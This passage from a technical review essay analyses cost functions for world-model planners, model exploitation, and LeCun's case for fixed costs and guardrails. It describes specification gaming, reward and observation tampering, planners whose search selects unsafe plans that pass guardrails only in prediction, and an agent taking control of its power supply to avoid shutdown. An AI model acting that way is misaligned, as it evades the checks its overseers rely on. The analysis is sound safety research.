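which is zero when the two kinds of distance rise and fall together perfectly. Half of the pairs come from the same short stretch of a recording and half from different recordings, so the embedding has to reflect both small and large differences. The physical states come from the simulator and are needed only in training.

SCALE raised average success on five tasks by 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points with ordinary CEM, and the largest gain was on Two-Room. With an improved version of CEM, the gains were 2.5 to 10.2 points.

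As a control, Hu, Zheng and colleagues trained LeWorldModel to predict the same physical states from its embeddings. This made the states easy to decode but hardly improved the correlation between the two distances. SCALE planned better than the control on four of the five tasks, which supports the idea that information has to affect the distance before a planner can use it. On Push-T the control did slightly better.

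A high correlation alone doesn't ensure successful planning. On Push-T, DINO-WM had a far higher correlation than LeWorldModel, but with the improved version of CEM it averaged 51.7% success, compared with 63.9% for LeWorldModel. DINO-WM's relative prediction error was about eight times as large as LeWorldModel's.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues derive a bound that includes both faults. For M candidate plans, let Q be the squared distance in physical state between a plan's real outcome and the goal. The plan with the lowest predicted cost exceeds the lowest available Q by at most

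2 s_q √(M(1 − ρ)) + (2 s_q / s_z)(2 C_z C + C²).

Here s_q and s_z are the standard deviations of Q and of real cost across the plans, and ρ is the correlation between Q and real cost. C_z is the largest real embedding distance to the goal, and C is the largest prediction error. The first part disappears if the embedding distance is perfect (ρ = 1), and the second if the predictor is perfect (C = 0).

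The bound is very loose. With 9,000 plans and a correlation of 0.99, the first part alone is about 19 standard deviations. One badly ranked plan hardly affects a correlation over 9,000 plans, but the search may select that plan.

PhyLatent also keeps LeWorldModel's fixed cost and uses physical states in training. It adds further training terms to make the embedding less sensitive to changes in appearance and to make different actions produce different predictions. On Cube, success rose from 69.67% to 81.67% overall, and from 26.67% to 60% on attempts in which the cube had to move farthest. Removing one of the added terms reduced the share of wrongly ranked states from 32.82% to 28.85% but also slightly lowered success, so the ranking measurements are only a rough guide to how well a model will plan.

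The Sensorimotor World Model, which learns to recover actions from its embeddings, reached 83.67% on Cube in the same comparison, without any labels for physical state.

Both SCALE and PhyLatent require a designer to choose which physical variables to use in training. SCALE leaves out velocities, for example. The cost formula stays fixed, but the designer's view of what matters still affects the cost through the encoder.

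### Learned costs compared with embedding distance

Several groups have replaced the distance itself. In Progress-JEPA, the cost of getting from embedding z to goal embedding g is

d(z, g) = ||u(z) − u(g)|| + max_k max(0, v_k(z) − v_k(g)),

where u and v are trained functions of the embedding and v_k is the k-th output of v. The first part is the same in both directions, but the second can differ, so this cost, unlike plain distance, can depend on the direction of travel. Training fits d to the number of steps between two frames of the same recording, and pushes up the cost between frames from different recordings.

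Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, kept the encoder and predictor frozen and trained a small network, called an adapter, that changes the embeddings just before the planner compares them. The adapter initially does nothing. The planner begins with starting positions near the goal, where the original distance works reasonably well. On a successful route, later images are usually closer to the goal, so training penalizes the adapter by

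max(0, m + cost of the later image − cost of the earlier image),

where m is a margin by which the later image should have the lower cost. The planner then starts from farther away, using the improved cost, and the process repeats.

This method learns from the planner's own attempts, so it requires a signal of which ones succeeded. That signal is in effect a reward, though it is used only to train the cost. On DotWall, a two-room task like Two-Room, the adapter trained on 6,121 attempts and raised success from 6 to 24 out of 25 for goals in the other room. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved the wall and the door, the adapted cost still ranked positions better than the original cost did, but they did not test planning in the changed rooms.

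The planner called S-JEPA, which Hu, He and colleagues describe in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, uses a predictor trained to remove noise from embeddings. To score a plan a, it adds noise to the goal embedding g and has the predictor reconstruct g from the noisy version, given the current state and the plan. The cost is

E(a) = Σ_τ λ_τ × average of ||f(g_τ, τ, a) − g||²,

where g_τ is the goal with noise level τ, f is the predictor's reconstruction, λ_τ is a weight, and the average is over random draws of the noise. If the plan is likely to lead to the goal, the predictor should reconstruct it well. At very high noise levels, g_τ contains no information about the goal, so f outputs the average predicted outcome and the cost becomes the ordinary embedding distance.

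The table shows success rates under the two costs, using the same trained encoder and predictor. CALVIN is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Stochastic Wall is a navigation task described below.

| Task | Embedding distance | Other cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DotWall | 54% | 98% | Mylonas and Spyropoulos |
| PointMaze | 82% | 96% | Mylonas and Spyropoulos |
| Two-Room | 99% | 100% | Bai and Xiong |
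| Reacher | 95% | 97% | Bai and Xiong |
| Push-T | 86% | 69% | Bai and Xiong |
| CALVIN | 32% | 46% | Hu, He and colleagues |
| Stochastic Wall | 42% | 86% | Hu, He and colleagues |

Together with Singh's results, this means a learned cost often beat the fixed one, mostly on tasks where the agent had to go around a wall or where outcomes were uncertain. The advantage on Reacher is doubtful. There, Bai and Xiong gave credit for progress along the way as well as for the final state. When they scored only the final state, Progress-JEPA succeeded in 74% of attempts and LeWorldModel in 86%.

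Push-T is a clear counterexample. Progress-JEPA's learned cost ranked frames by time better than embedding distance did, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.79, but planning with it was much less successful. Nearly all the failures came after the agent had reached the block. On average, 14.3 of 50 attempts failed at that stage with the learned cost, compared with 6.0 with embedding distance.

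A step count may be too coarse for the final adjustments, because a slightly askew block is only a step or two from its target. Bai and Xiong also tried using the learned cost far from the block and the distance near it, but this reached only 77.6%.

Training on step counts helped even when the planner didn't use the learned cost. On Cube, Progress-JEPA planned with embedding distance and succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for LeWorldModel. A good way to use such data may therefore be to improve the embedding without changing the cost.

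S-JEPA's advantage depends on uncertainty. In Stochastic Wall, one of the wall's two openings is blocked, and the agent can't see which. The goal lies just beyond the wall, between the openings. A plan that goes through an opening has two possible outcomes, and a planner that uses embedding distance compares the goal with their average. That average is farther from the goal than a position directly in front of the wall is, so the planner stops at the wall.

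When the same opening was always free, the two costs did equally well. S-JEPA's lead grew to 44 percentage points when both openings were equally likely to be free. On the ordinary versions of PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, S-JEPA was much faster than DINO-WM but no more successful.

Hu, He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on five tasks, with 20 trials per task. Given a goal image, S-JEPA succeeded in 85 of 100 trials. A baseline based on V-JEPA 2-AC's method, with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and embedding distance as the cost, succeeded in 60, including 14 of 20 at reaching and 9 of 20 at pressing a button.

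It was not V-JEPA 2-AC itself, and both predictors were trained further on 200 recordings from that arm. The two systems also used different predictors, so the cost may not explain the whole difference. In CALVIN, where the researchers measured the two effects separately, the new cost contributed 14 of the 19 points gained and the new predictor contributed 5.

### When the search finds the predictor's errors

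A better cost can't help if the predicted embeddings are wrong. In the Metaworld robot-arm tasks mentioned earlier, Jia and colleagues applied DINO-WM's cost to both the predicted and the real outcomes of the executed plans. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the cost scored 0.94 at separating successes from failures on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones. The hand-written cost and the embedding were therefore adequate for these tasks, and the prediction step lost nearly all of the information about success.

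In one task, the arm had to open a door. The predicted outcome of the plan CEM chose, when decoded into an image, showed the door open, but in the simulator the door stayed half open. In all 68 cases where the lowest-cost plan CEM found failed, the real cost was higher than the predicted cost, typically 2.3 times as high.

The fourfold larger search did not help DINO-WM on Metaworld, even though it found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks. The size of the reduction in predicted cost had almost no correlation with the change in real cost. On Push-T, where the main problem was missed plans, the correlation for DINO-WM was 0.51.

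Jia and colleagues also tried a method that did not use the model. They found the 30 recorded action sequences in which the robot hand's start and end positions best matched the task, averaged them and executed the result. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. When they used the model to choose the best of the same 30 sequences, it solved at most 87. The comparison somewhat favors averaging, because success required the hand to end in the right place and the averaging method had used the hand's goal position to select the recordings, but the model's choices came from those same recordings.

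Results were similar for V-JEPA 2-AC in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. Its planner solved 80 of 90 short tasks taken from demonstrations of picking up a bottle, but a robot that stood still would have solved 69, because most tasks required only a small movement of the hand. On separate tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC's cost separated successes from failures with a score of 0.97 on real outcomes and 0.38 on predictions. A score below 0.5 means that failures tended to receive lower predicted costs than successes.

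V-JEPA 2-AC learned from video of real robots, so the unfamiliar look of the simulator may have caused some of these errors. The test is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on a real arm.

The search method matters as well as the predictor. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap between real and predicted cost while DINO-WM planned on PointMaze. The gap grew steadily with gradient descent but stayed close to zero with CEM. One likely reason is that gradient descent improves a single plan by following the predictor's slope, which can lead it to an isolated error. CEM moves toward regions where many sampled plans score well, so an isolated error has less influence. The Metaworld results show that CEM offers no protection when errors are larger or more widespread.

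Their most successful remedy was adversarial training, the method described earlier that retrains the predictor on recordings with small, harmful changes. Its objective is

min over the predictor P of the average of max ||P(z_t + δ_z, a_t + δ_a) − z_(t+1)||²,

where z_t and a_t are the recorded embedding and action, z_(t+1) is the next embedding, and the maximum is over changes δ_z and δ_a within a fixed size. Finding the worst change exactly would be slow, so Agrawal and colleagues take a single step in the direction that increases the error.

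Adversarial training narrowed the gap between real and predicted cost, and gradient descent then matched or beat CEM on most of the simulated tasks in about a tenth of the time. On Reacher, gradient descent succeeded in 76% of attempts and CEM in 66%.

A drawback of the objective is that it keeps the original outcome as the target even though a different action would lead to a different outcome. The predictor therefore learns to respond less to small changes in the action. This makes the cost smoother but may reduce accuracy near points of contact, as may a cap on how much each layer can magnify its input. Agrawal and colleagues found that planning gets worse when the changes are too large.

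### Which failures count as specification gaming

A joint-embedding planner would be gaming its specification if it reached a real outcome whose embedding is close to the goal embedding but did not do the task. None of these experiments found a clear case of this.

The faulty-embedding case in Cube comes closest to specification gaming. The objective ranked a bad outcome above a good one, an inversion that is hard to avoid under the exploitation theorem. But the bad outcome still had a real cost of 207.37, compared with zero for an exact match. The planner scored badly on its own objective, and would have scored even worse if it had succeeded at the task. The distant goals in Two-Room are similar, because the agents that moved away ended where the cost was close to its maximum. In both cases the objective was wrong, but the planner didn't achieve a good score by exploiting it.

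The evidence for model exploitation is much stronger. In the faulty-prediction case in Cube, a plan with a predicted cost of 2.87 had a real cost of 227.16, and the search passed over a better plan whose prediction was more accurate. The Metaworld failures followed the same pattern across dozens of tasks and persisted when the search became larger. Gradient descent on PointMaze also lowered the predicted cost without lowering the real one. All of these planners used a fixed cost, which did not protect them from errors in the predictor.

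The missed plans on Push-T are ordinary search failures. The failure on Stochastic Wall is also ordinary and comes from a cost that cannot represent two possible outcomes. The model correctly predicted where stopping at the wall would lead, but the planner underrated the better plan. The appearance case in Cube could be goal misgeneralization if the arm had skillfully moved the cube somewhere else, but Zeng and colleagues report only that it failed.

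The design of these tests may explain the lack of clear specification gaming. The goal image usually comes from a recording or the simulator, and success depends on the positions of objects shown in the image, so a planner that reaches a close match has usually completed the task. A better test would use goals that the image describes incompletely, such as a table with no cup on it, and check whether the planner merely hides the cup.

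## The argument that fixed costs and guardrails make planners safe

The experiments on joint-embedding planners found many wrong predictions and misleading embeddings, but no clear specification gaming. Yann LeCun argues that developers can make such planners safe by design, by giving them a cost that training can't change and letting them act only to minimize it. His argument concerns a larger architecture than LeWorldModel, and that architecture has both a fixed cost and a learned one.

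### LeCun's case for an unchangeable cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that assigns a cost to every state s that it predicts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), with IC(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) and TC(s) = Σ v_j TC_j(s).

IC is the hand-written intrinsic cost, and TC is the critic, a network trained to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent searches for the action sequence with the lowest total cost over the predicted states, executes the first action or first few actions, and plans again.

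LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also thinks an objective is easier to engineer than a full set of programmed behaviors, and more robust, because an agent can find another way to meet it when conditions change. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* includes violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints in the intrinsic cost. In later talks, LeCun calls such cost terms guardrails. LeCun (2023) defines them in lecture slides as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and LeCun (2024) asks for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning".

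LeCun proposed hardwiring AI systems so that "the only actions they can take" serve objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He made the proposal in a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He considers submission to humans and empathy the most important guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes simpler ones from the same post, such as not running people over and not swinging a robot arm near them.

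LeCun's April 2026 slides, *World Models*, describe a search in which the task cost applies to the final predicted state and guardrail costs apply to the predicted states along the way. The website of his company, AMI Labs, similarly describes systems that are "controllable and safe" and plan "subject to safety guardrails".

LeCun's most recent statements are less categorical. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that future objective-driven systems should be able to check safety constraints before they act. He admitted that this is not simple but called it an engineering problem, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he also said developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards.

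In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes for recent incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". But an agent can do exactly what it was asked to do and still produce a result that nobody wanted. A planner that minimizes a hand-written cost has the same problem if the cost is incomplete.

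The 2022 design also leaves two ways around the intrinsic cost. The first is the configurator, a module that sets the weights u_i and v_j for each task. It could set a guardrail's weight to zero without changing the guardrail's formula, so designers would have to fix the guardrail weights too. The second is a reactive mode for situations in which planning would be too slow. The agent trains a policy to imitate its planner's choices, and that policy then acts without using the world model or the cost. Guardrails therefore can't block the policy's actions, and the policy can misgeneralize like any other.

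### What a fixed cost removes

The best argument for a fixed cost is that it removes several known causes of failure. One such cause is error in a reward predictor, which probably produced DreamerV3's imagined rewards in AntMaze.

A fixed cost also removes the reward channel, the mechanism that delivers reward to the agent. A reinforcement learning agent learns from any number that arrives through this channel, so it can learn to tamper with the channel. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) includes several tests of such tampering. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a faulty tile gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. An ordinary agent learns to keep pressing the tile, which moves the box down. A joint-embedding planner given a picture of the box at the top as its goal would have no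 reason to do this, because the 5 points never enter its cost.

A planner with a fixed cost would still be vulnerable to tampering with what it sees. In the Tomato Watering test from "AI Safety Gridworlds", the agent should water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. Suppose a planner's goal image shows watered tomatoes and its training recordings include the bucket. An accurate predictor would predict that stepping into the bucket produces the goal image, so the planner would go there. Its actual cost would be close to zero while the tomatoes dried out, a clear case of specification gaming.

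The third advantage is that training can't change a fixed formula. An agent with a learned objective may receive misleading rewards and start to value the wrong thing. Opryshko and colleagues try to prevent this by having the agent judge each change by its current values. When a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the predicted one, the agent does the following:

1. It copies its networks and trains one copy with the new experience and another without it, for the same number of steps.
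2. It runs both resulting policies in a model of the environment and scores them by predicted rewards plus a final value estimate, much as TD-MPC2 scores plans. Both scores come from the agent's current reward model and value function, held fixed for the comparison.
3. It keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score.

In Box Moving, a policy that has learned from the faulty tile spends its time pushing the box down. The current reward model gives this policy a low score, so the agent discards the experience. If every policy's score is within ε of its true value, the difference between two scores is off by at most 2ε, so the agent will reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε.

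Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, agents with this check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults. On the robots, an agent that stopped learning altogether after its initial training did much worse, so freezing everything keeps an objective stable but hurts performance. A fixed cost avoids this trade-off because the predictor can keep learning while the formula stays the same.

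The results also show how much protecting a learned objective depends on clean initial data and an accurate transition model. The agents started with data free of reward hacking, and most tests used the environment's true dynamics to compare the two policies. In Tomato Watering, the check worked only with a transition model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. When the model treated the tomatoes as watered because the bucket made them look that way, the agent could not detect the problem using its current values.

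Even if the formula for a cost or guardrail is fixed, the meaning of its inputs can change. Suppose a guardrail uses one number in the embedding as the distance between a blade and a hand. If developers retrain the encoder, that number may come to represent something else, such as the lighting, and the unchanged guardrail will then restrict that instead. LeWorldModel avoids this problem after training because its encoder is frozen, but LeCun's agent is supposed to keep learning.

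### Byrnes's objection and the trainable critic

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects mainly that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's examples of terms for it include hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that must avoid an empty battery, and that expects people might not recharge it, has a reason to take control of its own power supply. Byrnes thinks removing those three terms wouldn't help much, because many other goals also give a capable agent reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. Even a hand-written curiosity term could bring back the noisy-TV problem.

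This part of the objection concerns agents far more capable than current planners. LeWorldModel plans 25 actions ahead and can't reason about whether anyone will recharge it. But writing the cost is already difficult for guardrails such as empathy, which have no obvious formula.

Byrnes considers how a developer might write such a cost anyway. The developer could have people label video frames by whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot, then train a network on the labels, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. The network would be immutable, but it would still be a learned reward predictor, so its scores could be wrong in situations unlike the labeled ones. The agent would have a reason to look for those situations. For example, it might discover that videos with a strange texture get an extremely high score for human happiness, and play them all day.

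The critic has the same weakness even if every intrinsic term is correct. In LeCun's simplest version, training minimizes

||IC(s_later) − TC(s)||²,

where s is a stored state and s_later a state that followed it. The critic therefore has to guess the future cost of states unlike any in its memory. When the agent searches widely for a plan, it will tend to find unusual plans whose cost the critic underestimates. The stored states can also come from imagined futures. The critic may then learn from the world model's mistakes, and the fixed formula would faithfully assign costs to events that never happened.

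The critic corresponds to the value function in Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2, so experiments on those agents are relevant evidence. TD-MPC2 greatly overestimated values even though the environment supplied the correct reward. LeCun includes a critic because running the world model far into the future takes a lot of computation, and because the agent needs a cost for intermediate goals. Leaving the critic out would avoid its errors, but the planner could then not account for outcomes beyond the steps it predicts.

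A critic is less dangerous than a wrong reward in one respect, because it is trained to predict the fixed intrinsic cost and real experience can correct it. In his April 2026 slides, LeCun recommends reinforcement learning only when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction, "to adjust the world model or the critic". As with other agents that keep learning, such corrections would miss errors about places the agent avoids, and they come too late if the first mistake is serious.

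*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture but calls the problem with the critic "unsolved even in humans", since people also mistake flaws in their own judgment for brilliant ideas. It recommends that agents rely more on scientific theories than on intuition, and that people and AI systems keep comparing their theories and settling disagreements. It describes these measures as responses, not solutions, so it largely concedes Byrnes's point.

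### An embedding distance trained as a value function

LeWorldModel has no critic, so Byrnes's second problem may seem not to apply to planners that use a plain embedding distance. But training can turn that distance into a critic without changing the formula. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, did this in a study that LeCun co-wrote. They defined the value of state s for goal g as

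V(s, g) = −||E(s) − E(g)||,

and trained the encoder E so that V approximates the discounted number of steps to the goal, with a minus sign. Each step before the goal costs 1, which is a hand-written rule, so the method needs no reward predictor.

For a recorded step from s to s′, training computes the difference

x = −1 + γ V(s′, g) − V(s, g).

A positive x means the step turned out better than V(s, g) predicted. The training loss is τx² if x is positive and (1 − τ)x² if it is negative, with τ close to 1. With τ = 0.9, for example, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. V therefore comes to reflect the best moves in the recordings, even when the recorded agents moved at random.

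Destrade and colleagues tested the planner on a space divided by a wall with a door and on mazes with new layouts. They ran the wall test once with small recorded movements and once with large ones. The table gives the share of successful attempts. Like Progress-JEPA's cost, the directional distance can depend on the direction of travel.

| Training of the encoder | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Maze |
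|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with a term against collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, directional distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value and prediction, directional distance | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The directional version did best in every test, though its 9-point lead in the maze could be chance because that test had only 80 attempts. Training the encoder for prediction at the same time made it worse. In these tests, embeddings trained only to represent value worked best for planning.

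These planners have both a fixed formula and a learned value function. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that the learned values are inaccurate, especially between distant states. One reason is that discounting shrinks the differences in value between goals that are far away. With γ = 0.9, goals 1 and 2 steps away have values of −1 and −1.9, a difference of 0.9. Between 20 and 21 steps the difference is only about 0.12, so a small error can reverse the order.

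They also note that the method is biased in random environments. Suppose a gate opens by chance one time in ten. Because training gives more weight to steps that turn out well, V will overweight the rare successes, and the embedding will place the gate closer to the goal than it should. The planner would then prefer the gate to a slower but reliable route.

Destrade and colleagues' result confirms that a fixed distance can include the learned objective Byrnes warned about. It doesn't show that the planner exploited errors in that objective, because the paper reports success rates and not the difference between predicted and real cost.

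### Whether random errors favor a wrong goal

Defenders of a hand-written cost can accept that the world model and the search will make mistakes but argue that these are fairly harmless. An error in predicting how a block slides may make the agent clumsy, but it gives the agent no reason to pursue a different goal competently. People also get by with imperfect models of the world, and LeWorldModel completes most Push-T attempts with an imperfect predictor.

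The weakness in this argument is that a planner's search tends to select plans whose costs it underestimates. Suppose a planner compares 300 plans that would all have a real cost of 100, and its predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The average predicted cost will be about 100, but the lowest will be about 71, because the smallest of 300 such errors is typically 2.9 standard deviations below zero. The apparent 29-point improvement is entirely prediction error.

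The errors have done no harm so far because all the plans are equally good, but they do when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose that 150 familiar plans each have a real cost of 100 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 2, while 150 unfamiliar plans each have a real cost of 120 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 20. The best-looking familiar plan will have a predicted cost of about 95, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 67. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan, even though all of them are worse than the familiar ones.

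The errors in this example are random, but the search consistently favors plans that lead to situations the model predicts badly. This differs from having a wrong goal in the usual sense, because the plans may have nothing else in common. Similarly, the wrong reward that reproduces a model's mistake may be an arbitrary pattern. A planner would look as if it had a wrong goal only if its errors were consistent, for instance if the model always confused one corner of a room with the target.

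The example overstates the danger for CEM, which copes better with isolated errors, as on PointMaze, than with the widespread ones on Metaworld.

### Guardrails that hold only in the prediction

A guardrail in LeCun's design applies to predicted states, so selection affects it too. Suppose a rule says that a blade must stay at least 10 centimeters from a person's hand. A planner considers 300 plans that would each bring the blade to 7 centimeters from the hand, and its predictions of that distance have a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. A plan passes the check if the predictor overestimates the distance by at least 3 centimeters, so about 20 of the 300 will pass even though they all break the rule. If cutting close to the hand also finishes the task sooner, the search will rank one of those plans above a safe one.

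The Cube and Metaworld experiments measured such gaps in task costs. Those planners had no guardrails, but a guardrail that uses the same predicted embeddings would have the same wrong information.

A safety margin helps if the errors have a known limit. Let G(z) be a guardrail function that is positive when state z breaks the rule, and suppose that moving z by a distance d changes G by at most Ld. If the predicted state ẑ is never more than B from the real one, then requiring

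G(ẑ) ≤ −LB

guarantees that G(z) ≤ 0 in reality. The error bound derived earlier for several prediction steps would supply B, but only if developers could establish its limit on the one-step error.

Wide margins also rule out useful actions. In the blade example, requiring a predicted distance of 16 centimeters would let through only about three in a million of the dangerous plans. It would also reject most plans that actually keep the blade 12 centimeters away, so the robot might be unable to hand someone a knife.

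If the planner adds a guardrail penalty to the task cost, as in the 2022 formula, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty. For example, the planner would still choose a plan that saves 50 points on the task and incurs a 30-point guardrail penalty. Treating the guardrail as a strict limit prevents this trade, but the designer must then decide what the robot does when no plan satisfies it, and stopping is not always safe.

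A separate proximity sensor could halt the arm without relying on the predictor, but it might react too late. An arm moving at 1 meter per second covers 10 centimeters in a tenth of a second.
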